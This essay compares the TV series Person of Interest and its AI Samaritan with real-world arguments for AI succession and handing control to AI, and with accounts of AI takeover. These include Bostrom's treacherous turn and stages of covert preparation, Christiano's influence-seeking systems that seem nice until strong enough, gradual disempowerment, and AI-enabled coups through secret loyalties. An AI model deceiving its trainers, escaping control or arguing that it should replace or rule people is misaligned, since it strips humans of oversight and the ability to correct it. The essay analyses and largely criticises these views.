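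Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, uses the term "worthy successor" for an intelligence so capable and morally valuable that people would gladly let it decide the future of life. He asks his podcast guests how to define and create one, and Sutton was a guest in the episode *Humanity Never Had Control in the First Place*. At a symposium he held in New York in September 2025, Faggella compared consciousness to a flame that humanity carries. If AI could carry the flame further and have better experiences than people can, he asked, shouldn't people let it?

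*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) cites Faggella as an example of successionists who oppose human torment and destruction but are open to digital species replacing humanity as we know it. David Shapiro, who once believed in succession himself, understands Faggella to mean that people have a duty to create a superior species and then step aside (*AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*, 2026).

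The word "worthy" makes Faggella's view more demanding than Sutton's. It implies that some successors would be unworthy, however intelligent, and that people can influence which kind they get.

### The critics and the replies

Kulveit thinks successionism is false and dangerous, but most of his essay is about why it spreads. People who build advanced AI usually know the argument that it could end human control, and they also want to see themselves as good. Obsolescence is a sad prospect and extinction a frightening one, yet after two centuries of progress people expect good things from technology. Kulveit argues that these tensions favour any idea that makes the builders heroes, puts them on the right side of history and promises a good future. Successionism does all of this, as do more common ideas, such as the belief that it is better if the good people build advanced AI first.

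He also thinks chatbots help spread these ideas. Users grow attached to chatbot personas that claim to be conscious, and some then campaign for AI rights.

Kulveit's account fits De Garis well, since he was trying to build the minds he feared, but it fits Moravec badly. Moravec wrote in 1988, when hardly anybody expected AI to take their job or take over the planet soon, and he seems to have been cheerful about it from the start. The account also can't show that successionists are wrong, as Kulveit accepts when he sets aside whether their views are true. People who want to go on existing also have a motive for rejecting succession.

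He makes his direct objections in an appendix. One is that humans and their institutions are far from their limits, so a wiser humanity should make the decision later, if anyone makes it at all. This is a strong point because extinction, unlike delay, is irreversible. Another is that most people want their own children to inherit the future, so succession would take force or trickery.

Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil, whom Kulveit quotes, answer the call for delay by saying that the only real choice is whether to hasten the technological revolution or wait for others to start it. Here they retreat from the claim that succession is good to the claim that it is coming. Kulveit describes a similar retreat, in which successionists defend the modest claim that some form of succession might one day be desirable, then carry on as if the forms likely to happen by default were good.

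Samuel makes a different criticism in Vox, arguing that value is always value to someone and that "we're valuable to us". A successionist can reply that conscious AIs would also be someone, and that their lives would be valuable to them. That is a fair answer to anyone who thinks only humans could matter, but it doesn't give people now alive a reason to disappear, just as the happiness of future Norwegians doesn't give present Danes a reason to disappear.

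Other defenders object to the way critics describe them. A commenter on *Alignment and succession*, an essay on the discussion site LessWrong, agrees that maximising a formula for value, such as entropy, would be a mistake. But he says someone could want to replace every human with a copy of an AI model they admired without maximising anything. He compares successors to an improved forest, which he would like to exist somewhere but not to replace every forest on Earth. If he means that, he wants AIs to live alongside people.

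Sutton answers worries about losing control by saying that most people never had any. He told Patel that ordinary citizens don't influence who controls nuclear weapons or governments. But millions of voters together can dismiss a government, even though one voter has almost no influence.

### How many people hold the view

There appears to be no published survey on whether AI researchers would welcome succession. The nearest evidence is *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of 111 AI experts. In it, 57% agreed that present or future AIs may have welfare that people should care about, 21% disagreed and 22% were neutral. Faggella's argument depends on AIs having such welfare, but someone can want to spare machines suffering without wanting them to replace people. Also, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. That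 doesn't count against Faggella's view, because he also fears the wrong successor.

The rest of the evidence on how many people hold this view is anecdotal. According to Futurism, the computer scientist Jaron Lanier told the Wall Street Journal that the people who believe humans should get out of AI's way are few but hold positions of great influence. Samuel met staff of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI at Faggella's symposium. Attendance doesn't prove agreement, since the former congressman Brad Carson went there to argue that AI should remain a tool. Faggella told Carson that this was probably the only room in the country where most people disagreed with him.

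The critical essay *Why I am not a successionist* claims that a large fraction of people working on AI safety would accept replacement by a sufficiently advanced and well-aligned AI. Their view could matter even if the true number is small. Zershaaneh Qureshi, summarising a podcast interview with the writer Jasmine Sun, writes that so few people can build the most advanced AI that their personal beliefs may shape decisions for everyone.

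Public statements by executives are hard to interpret. On 5 October 2026 Musk posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars is "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system. Torres's *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (2026) notes that many readers, including the AI researcher Gary Marcus, thought he was endorsing the replacement of humanity. He may have been, which would be a remarkable change for the man whom Page called a speciesist. But Musk didn't write that people must die out, and people could be proud of what superintelligence achieves while they are still alive.

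Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, used the same image in 2017 for an outcome he wanted to avoid. In a blog post quoted in The Nation's *The "Merge" With AI Has Already Begun*, he wrote that people could either be the bootloader for digital intelligence and then fade away, or work out how to merge with it. In May 2026 he said OpenAI wanted to build tools to elevate people, "not entities to replace them".

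People who want to merge with machines complicate any count of those who welcome machine successors. Émile P. Torres (2026), in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, objects that the label covers only people who want separate machines to displace humanity. Others want transformed humans to do it, for example by copying their minds into computers. Torres thinks that would end the human species just as surely, and that journalists who write only about AI successionists make the wish to replace humanity look rarer than it is. The two groups can overlap, since Moravec wanted both robot descendants and copied minds.

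### People who would hand over control

Teslo reports that another view, which she calls "handoverism", is much more common in San Francisco. Its supporters want humanity to survive but entrust its direction to AI. She had lived in the city for only three weeks, so her report is weak evidence of how common the view is, but the distinction is useful. Michael Parekh (2026), in *‘Handoverism’. Who Wants to Hand AI the Keys?*, describes handoverism as giving up control gently and by choice.

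The blogger Scott Alexander gives the clearest defence. In the most ambitious version he discusses, which he calls "God", people build a godlike AI, satisfy themselves that it is fully aligned (that it shares the goals they want it to have), and ask it to arrange the world as it sees fit. Teslo asks how anybody could establish that the AI was benevolent, and when most of humanity would get to consent.

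An earlier example is the engineer Anthony Levandowski, who founded an AI church, Way of the Future, in 2015, while *Person of Interest* was still on the air. Two years later he told Wired that he wanted a peaceful transfer of control of the planet from humans to "whatever". He thought a machine would treat people better if it remembered that they had helped it. He compared well-behaved humans to pets, which get food and medical care, and troublesome ones to animals that bite.

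Levandowski's comparison describes life under Samaritan fairly well, including what happens to those who bite.

### Whether Greer is a successionist

The table places Greer beside the others. Alexander's row refers to the version he calls "God".

| | Will AI take over anyway? | Would that be good? | What should people do? | What happens to people? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec | Yes | Yes | Help, then bow out | Some copy themselves into machines; the rest retire |
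| De Garis | Only if the Cosmists win | He leans towards yes, with dread | Choose a side | Billions die in the war |
| Page, as reported | He calls it the natural next step | Yes | Leave digital minds free | Not reported |
| Sutton | Yes | Yes | Cooperate and not resist | They live alongside AIs, merge with them or give way |
| Faggella | Its form depends on people | Only if the successor is worthy | Build it carefully, then step aside | Other species eventually replace them |
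| Alexander | His case doesn't depend on it | Yes, if people have confirmed its goals | Let it arrange the world | They live on under its direction |
| Greer | Another superintelligence will arise | Yes | Obey | They live on, except those it kills |

Moravec, Page, Sutton and Faggella ask people to help the machines, leave them free or step aside, but not to obey them. That is reasonable if the machines are heirs, since parents help their children without obeying them. Greer does ask for obedience, which makes sense only if people remain to take orders.

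Sutton would probably object to Samaritan more than anyone else in the table would. NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge* reports his warning that central authorities "will take too much power and abuse it and become authoritarian", and he wants many agents to cooperate without a central authority. Greer thinks division is humanity's great fault and wants a single mind to end it. Sutton's position has a difficulty, though, because if power flows to the most intelligent agents, one agent that pulled far enough ahead could gather all of it. Samaritan blocks other people's AI research to protect its lead.

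The Titans story Greer told Kara Stanton is the best evidence that he belongs with the successionists. According to MetaFilter's *Person of Interest* recap of the third-season finale, the Titans feared the new gods, their own children, so much that they ate them, but Zeus survived and the Titans died. If people are the Titans, the older generation goes and its children inherit, as in Moravec. Finch, who Greer complains hobbled the Machine, would then be a parent who eats his child, and Greer's complaint would resemble Sutton's objection to keeping AIs in slavery.

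But Greer appears to cast people as the mortals in this story, not the Titans. In the Greek poet Hesiod's version, the Titans end up in a prison beneath the earth and the new gods go on to rule mortals, who are a separate race. Greer's machine gods are likewise meant to rule humanity. He also told the story several years before he had Samaritan, to an embittered assassin he was trying to recruit. What he tells Finch in "A House Divided" is better evidence of his views, and there he talks about justice and structure for a world that still has people in it.

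His new order also has a place for humans, since it removes governments but leaves a population for Samaritan to manage. PopMatters' *This Is the Next World* similarly reads him as wanting Samaritan to bring order to the world. Even the ark he describes to Finch is meant to save people, although Samaritan chooses the passengers.

Greer praises Samaritan's brilliance, but he also never gives the successionists' main reason, that a machine's experiences could be worth more than human ones or that the universe would be better with more minds like it. Root comes closer to that when she reveres the Machine for what it is. In Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?*, Alexander says he would accept AIs as successors more readily if they were conscious, were many distinct individuals and cared about things such as art and philosophy. Samaritan is a single system that talks about efficiency.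 Greer could concede that it would be a poor successor without weakening his case for obeying it.

Greer is a successionist under a broad definition, which covers anyone who accepts AI as the leading form of intelligence and so includes everybody who would hand over control. He isn't one under Samuel's narrower definition, in which AI is the rightful heir even if people go extinct. "Handoverist" fits him better, though he skips both safeguards that make the idea attractive to its defenders. He never satisfies himself that Samaritan is benevolent, and he uses a bombing to bring about the handover that Parekh's handoverists want people to choose.

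The distinction may not last under the rule Greer wants. Torres argues that superior beings would soon stop sharing resources with a humanity they had no use for. That doesn't necessarily follow, because people look after many things they have no use for, such as very old dogs. But Samaritan keeps people alive for the information they produce, and if it found another source, it could decide that it no longer needed them. Greer asked it for its commands without reserving the right to refuse any, so his own argument would require him to obey that decision too.

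## How far the story fits accounts of AI takeover and concentrated power

Greer seizes power to give it to a machine, which nobody quite does in the best-known accounts of losing control to AI. In one account, institutions gradually stop needing people, who lose influence without anyone planning it. In another, a single system suddenly takes over. In a third, a small group seizes power with AI and keeps it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom published the classic account of sudden takeover, *Superintelligence*, in July 2014, between the show's third and fourth seasons. The main texts of the other two accounts came out after the series ended.

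### Losing influence without a takeover

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher then at OpenAI, gave an early version of the gradual account in *What failure looks like* (2019). He thought AI catastrophe probably wouldn't come from a malicious AI catching its makers by surprise. One of his worries was that machine learning makes it much easier to reach goals people can measure than goals they can't. A campaign that wants Bob to vote for Alice can try different messages and keep whichever works, but trial and error won't help Bob work out whether Alice would build the society he wants, because nobody can measure whether his answer is right.

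This becomes dangerous once AI systems run large parts of society. Christiano's examples include law enforcement that aims to reduce complaints and make people feel safe. It could eventually do so by hiding its failures, suppressing complaints and manipulating citizens. For a while people would still be getting richer, so thoughtful observers would disagree about whether anything was wrong. There might never be a moment when everyone saw that things had gone badly wrong.

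He also worried about systems that seek influence. Training keeps whatever performs well, and a system that seeks influence has a good reason to perform well until it has enough. If people give more responsibility to systems that seem nice, seeming nice becomes the best strategy. Finch faces this problem when he builds the Machine. According to PopMatters, he made more than forty earlier attempts, and each one tried to deceive or kill him within hours of starting up. Discarding them favours a system that means no harm, but it also favours one that hides its intentions for longer, so Finch's lasting doubts about the Machine are reasonable.

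*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose power without any AI system seeking it. It argues that economies, cultures and states serve people as well as they do partly because of deliberate acts such as voting, striking and choosing what to buy, but mostly because these systems can't run without people. A customer can buy coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas work for wages, and she has money because somebody pays for her work too. In the United States, pay for labour has stayed at around 60% of national output for over a century. States need taxpayers, soldiers and educated workers, which has given them reasons to build schools and extend political rights.

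AI could end that dependence. A company that insists that humans make its decisions may lose business to one that doesn't, so managers hand more decisions to AI even if they would rather not. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens. Companies can use their growing wealth to push laws and public opinion towards further automation. All of this could happen even if every AI system did what its designers intended.

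People might not notice the loss, because they could grow richer throughout. Suppose people receive all of an economy's income, and the economy then grows tenfold while their income doubles. They now receive only a fifth of the total and have much less say in what the economy produces. Kulveit and colleagues call this *relative disempowerment*. In *absolute disempowerment*, AI systems outcompete people for land, energy and raw materials until people struggle to meet basic needs.

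On the AI safety research podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano explained why a society could not simply take back work it had delegated to something like 100 billion AI employees. It would have no other way to get the work done, and the AIs could stop anyone who tried to undo the change.

### A sudden takeover by one system

In the extract *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, Bostrom imagines years in which driverless cars have fewer accidents and military robots hit their targets more precisely as their software improves. Everyone concludes that smarter AI is safer. Researchers then develop a far more general system, test it in an isolated environment and find that it cooperates. After they release it, it turns against them.

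He calls this the *treacherous turn*. An AI cooperates while it is weak, then strikes without warning once it is strong enough. It need not have planned a betrayal from the start. An AI whose goal is to make its sponsor happy might please him with good work until it becomes clever enough to put electrodes in the pleasure centres of his brain.

*Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's summary of Bostrom's sixth chapter, lists the stages of an AI takeover. Researchers build a system that helps more and more with improving itself, until it does most of the improving. It then prepares in secret, pretending to be nice and escaping human control if it needs to. Finally it acts openly, perhaps killing people first to remove opposition. Bostrom calls the position it needs a *decisive strategic advantage*, which the EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* defines as superiority sufficient for complete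 world domination.

The summary also names six skills that would help such a system: improving its own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technological research and making money. Samaritan has some of each. It looks for algorithms to improve itself, plans elections, recruits people through a game, forges criminal records, engineers a flu virus and buys companies. But Bostrom counts a skill as a "superpower" only if it substantially exceeds what the rest of the world can do combined. Samaritan's skills may not meet that standard, because the rest of its world includes the Machine.

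The computer scientist Ernest Davis objected that a large gain in intelligence need not bring a large gain in power. Bostrom compares the gap between a supercomputer and a human to the gap between a human and a mouse. Davis asked whether an elephant and a mouse might be a better comparison, since elephants have large brains but don't rule over mice. The third season largely fits his objection, since Samaritan becomes powerful only because officials give it access to the government's data.

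### A small group with AI

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025) examined the third possibility in *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report for the research organisation Forethought. People trying to seize a country have needed many helpers, who could refuse. In Moscow in August 1991, elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed. AI that could do the helpers' work would remove this obstacle.

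Davidson and his co-authors describe three dangers. A leader could replace staff with AI systems that obey only him. Systems could have *secret loyalties*, appearing to serve their users while really serving somebody else. Or a few people could keep the most capable systems to themselves, so that nobody else could match their planning or hacking. Secret loyalties could last a long time, because AI systems that help build their successors could pass the loyalty on. The recommended safeguards include rules against using AI for coups, audits for hidden loyalties, and giving several independent bodies access to the same capabilities.

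Samaritan looks very much like a secretly loyal system. Garrison believes it will serve the government, and Control's operatives kill the people it names, but only Decima knows how it works. Nobody in Washington checked what Samaritan did when Greer's interests differed from the government's, which an audit for hidden loyalties would have had to include.

Greer differs from the coup leader in this account because he asks Samaritan for its commands, while a coup leader wants a system loyal to himself. But a coup leader might accidentally give an AI the power that Greer gives Samaritan deliberately. He has to trust it with the police, the army and the data, and if its aims turn out to differ from his, it is well placed to keep control of all three.

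### The five operations side by side

The first three rows of the table show the accounts in their typical forms, and the last five show Samaritan's operations. AI-assisted coups can also be gradual, for example when an elected leader dismantles the checks on his power over several years.

| | Hidden or open? | Gradual or sudden? | Who gives the orders? | Whose approval does it need? | Could people reverse it? |
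|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual loss of influence | Open, but hard to recognise | Gradual | Nobody | Many small decisions by companies, states and consumers | Early on, but not later |
| Sudden takeover | Hidden, then open | Sudden | The AI | Its makers', to let it out | No |
| Coup with AI | Hidden, then open | Usually sudden | A few people | Very few people's, because AI replaces the rest | Hardly, once the armed forces obey the group |
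| Staged attack | A public bombing with a hidden author | One night, after four years of preparation | Greer | McCourt's and Garrison's, with help from Control | Yes, by withdrawing the feeds |
| Rigged elections | Hidden | Sudden in each race | Samaritan | None, but officials must accept the count | Yes, by a hand count soon afterwards |
| Crime wave and market attack | Public effects, hidden cause | A few days | Samaritan | None | Share prices yes, deaths no |
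| Captured companies and officials | Hidden | Gradual | Samaritan, through Greer and Travers | Owners who accept its money; officials who keep using its warnings | Less easily each month |
| Killing of "deviants" | Hidden behind false explanations | Steady, with one burst in the Correction | Samaritan | Control's at first, then nobody's | No |

The public never learns who is behind any of the five, and Samaritan relies heavily on existing institutions. Dawson becomes governor under New York's constitution. The police record the false causes of death, and newspapers report a serial killer. Samaritan rarely has to break an institution, because it can supply false information and let the institution carry on as usual.

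The operations differ most in whether officials can refuse them. In the spring of 2014, Greer has to win over a committee chairman and a senator, and he needs Control's help with the White House. A year later, Samaritan carries out the Correction without any official's consent.

The operations also become harder to undo. Cutting off the feeds would have stopped Samaritan at the beginning. By May 2015, that might not have been enough, because the tablets and Khan's antivirus software had given Samaritan other sources of information. Taking control of companies weakened the only safeguard left from the original deal.

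The story therefore begins as a coup and then comes closest to the "bloodless revolution" that Christiano mentions briefly. Influence-seeking systems might work legally, or by manipulation and deception, until leaders find that they have authority on paper but cannot direct their institutions. Christiano imagines military leaders who issue an order and find that it has no effect. Much the same happens to Control when she demands to see Travers's computer and he shuts off her warnings. Samaritan's takeover is not bloodless, but the quiet transfer of authority fits. Samaritan never reaches Bostrom's open stage and spends all nineteen months of its rule in what he would call covert preparation.

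Critics' descriptions of the series also point to different accounts, though the critics don't mention those accounts. TV Obsessive describes Samaritan as the "cold and unfeeling global dictator" that Greer's people think humanity needs, and adds that they see themselves as the heroes. That fits a coup or Bostrom's takeover. In PopMatters, Abigail Nussbaum pays more attention to small interferences, such as Samaritan reordering a small town's government to hide a factory that makes brain implants for controlling its operatives. Many minor characters sense that something has changed but can't describe it, while most people go on with their lives. This is closer to Christiano's account, in which many people have a vague feeling that something has gone wrong.

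### The simulated world in ".exe"

Finch's team resists Samaritan throughout the main story, so viewers only see how it would rule unopposed in the episode ".exe", where the Machine shows Finch simulations of a world in which he never built it.

Most of these scenes are about private lives, and the results are mixed. Finch's business partner Nathan Ingram, who died before the series began, is alive, and their company is still running, but Finch has never met Grace. Joss Carter, a detective who died in the third season, has become a lieutenant. Reese gets home in time to save Jessica, the woman he loved, but she later leaves him and he kills himself. The Doux Reviews critic sees a hint that there have been more attacks, but finds that the world "is not demonstrably different". Finch says something similar to the Machine, which asks him whether he is sure.

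The last simulation reveals who is in charge when Greer sends Root to kill Garrison for questioning Samaritan's purpose. This changes how the earlier scenes look, since Shaw's information came from Samaritan and the police are solving crimes with a new DNA database. If Samaritan can read that database, as seems likely, it has obtained through a useful police tool the DNA that it needs a flu outbreak to collect in the main story.

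The Doux critic wasn't sure why Root's scene should change Finch's mind when Reese's did not. Root's scene probably does so because it shows that nobody is left to prevent losses as terrible as the one in Reese's. Root and Finch are among the few people skilled enough to fight Samaritan, but in that world she serves it and he has no reason to suspect that it exists.

The episode doesn't explain how Samaritan came to power there, but the main story suggests one possibility. Without the Machine, the NSA would have had a reason to keep paying Claypool until a fast enough chip existed. Garrison's complaint that Samaritan has exceeded its mandate implies that somebody officially gave it one. If the government bought Samaritan and switched it on, Greer wouldn't have needed Vigilance or the bomb, and a lawful purchase could have led to the same result as the coup.

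Christiano's worry about measurement applies well to this world. Every kind of case is down except missing persons, so a police force that judged itself by its totals would think it was succeeding. The economic argument in Kulveit and colleagues' *Gradual Disempowerment* applies less well. In that paper, people lose influence because they are no longer useful, but the show's Americans have lost their political influence while remaining useful. Viewers don't see anyone lose a job to a machine, the police still need detectives, and Samaritan still needs Shaw to shoot people.

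### A single agent with a plan

Samaritan's rule also differs from the gradual account because it is deliberate and the work of one agent. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), which sorts AI dangers by their features, classes gradual loss of control as unintentional and as the work of many agents, with no single defining event.

This changes what people could do about it. An investigator can look for a culprit, using evidence that may include an altered vote count or an electricity bill. In the gradual account, each company that replaces its staff can truthfully explain its decision, and there is no conspiracy to expose. Laws on taxation, ownership and who may make which decisions would be more useful than investigations.

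The series also leaves out the competition that drives the gradual account, because Samaritan sabotages other people's AI research. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) critiques the scenario of Kulveit and colleagues together with one by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in which many smaller disruptions add up to a catastrophe. According to the critique, such accounts assume that AI will keep progressing without interruption. In the series, Samaritan interrupts that progress. Companies might adopt AI slowly, and people might keep their jobs for longer than in a free market, because a monopolist is holding the technology back.

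In *Gradual Disempowerment* and *AI-Enabled Coups*, ordinary people lose their hold on power because AI can do their work. Samaritan still needs people to work for it, but it gets a similar result by hiding whom they work for, which keeps most of them from refusing. Secrecy is less reliable than automation, because people who learn the truth can stop cooperating, while people who have lost their jobs to AI have no work to withhold.

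### Assassins

Samaritan's killers are another weakness, since each is a possible witness. The gradual account doesn't need assassins, because competitors push aside anyone who resists. For example, a newspaper that insisted on human reporters would lose readers to a cheaper one. Samaritan has a journalist murdered in Budapest, but according to Nussbaum it also buys and sells newspapers to get rid of troublesome journalists. The second method suits a hidden ruler better, because sacking a journalist attracts much less attention than murdering one.

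The quiet accounts still involve force. If armies and police forces become largely automated, whatever controls them can overrule people without shooting many of them. Samaritan, by contrast, uses human gunmen, and Reese can shoot back at them.

Samaritan's small number of gunmen is less of a problem than it seems. Its 900 or so assets are roughly the strength of one battalion, and Davidson and his co-authors note that coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when other forces stayed out of the way. In the series, other forces stay out of the way because they don't know there is anything to oppose.

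### Whether a virus could end it

The ending is the hardest part of the story to reconcile with any of the three accounts. A reader of the Doux review found it anticlimactic that defeating Samaritan takes only a virus. Bostrom expects a system to escape its makers' control first and to act openly only when nobody can stop it. Samaritan has not eliminated the two opponents who can destroy it, so by Bostrom's standard it never gained a decisive strategic advantage.

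The virus works partly because it has a single target. In the gradual account, thousands of companies would run many different systems, and if someone destroyed them all, the companies would still have the same reasons to buy new ones. Christiano expects that some states might try to slow down and would soon fall behind economically and militarily.

Finch also has the Machine's help, which nobody in those accounts can count on. His success shows that a second superintelligence can help remove the first, but it is little evidence of what people could do alone, as they would have to in the simulated world.

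Even with that help, the virus damages much of the world's computing. Christiano's point about reversal applies here, since a society that has handed more work to its machines loses more by switching them off. Finch can still accept the damage in 2015, when hospitals, farms and power stations have human staff who can work around a failure. After several more decades of Samaritan's rule, far fewer people might know how.
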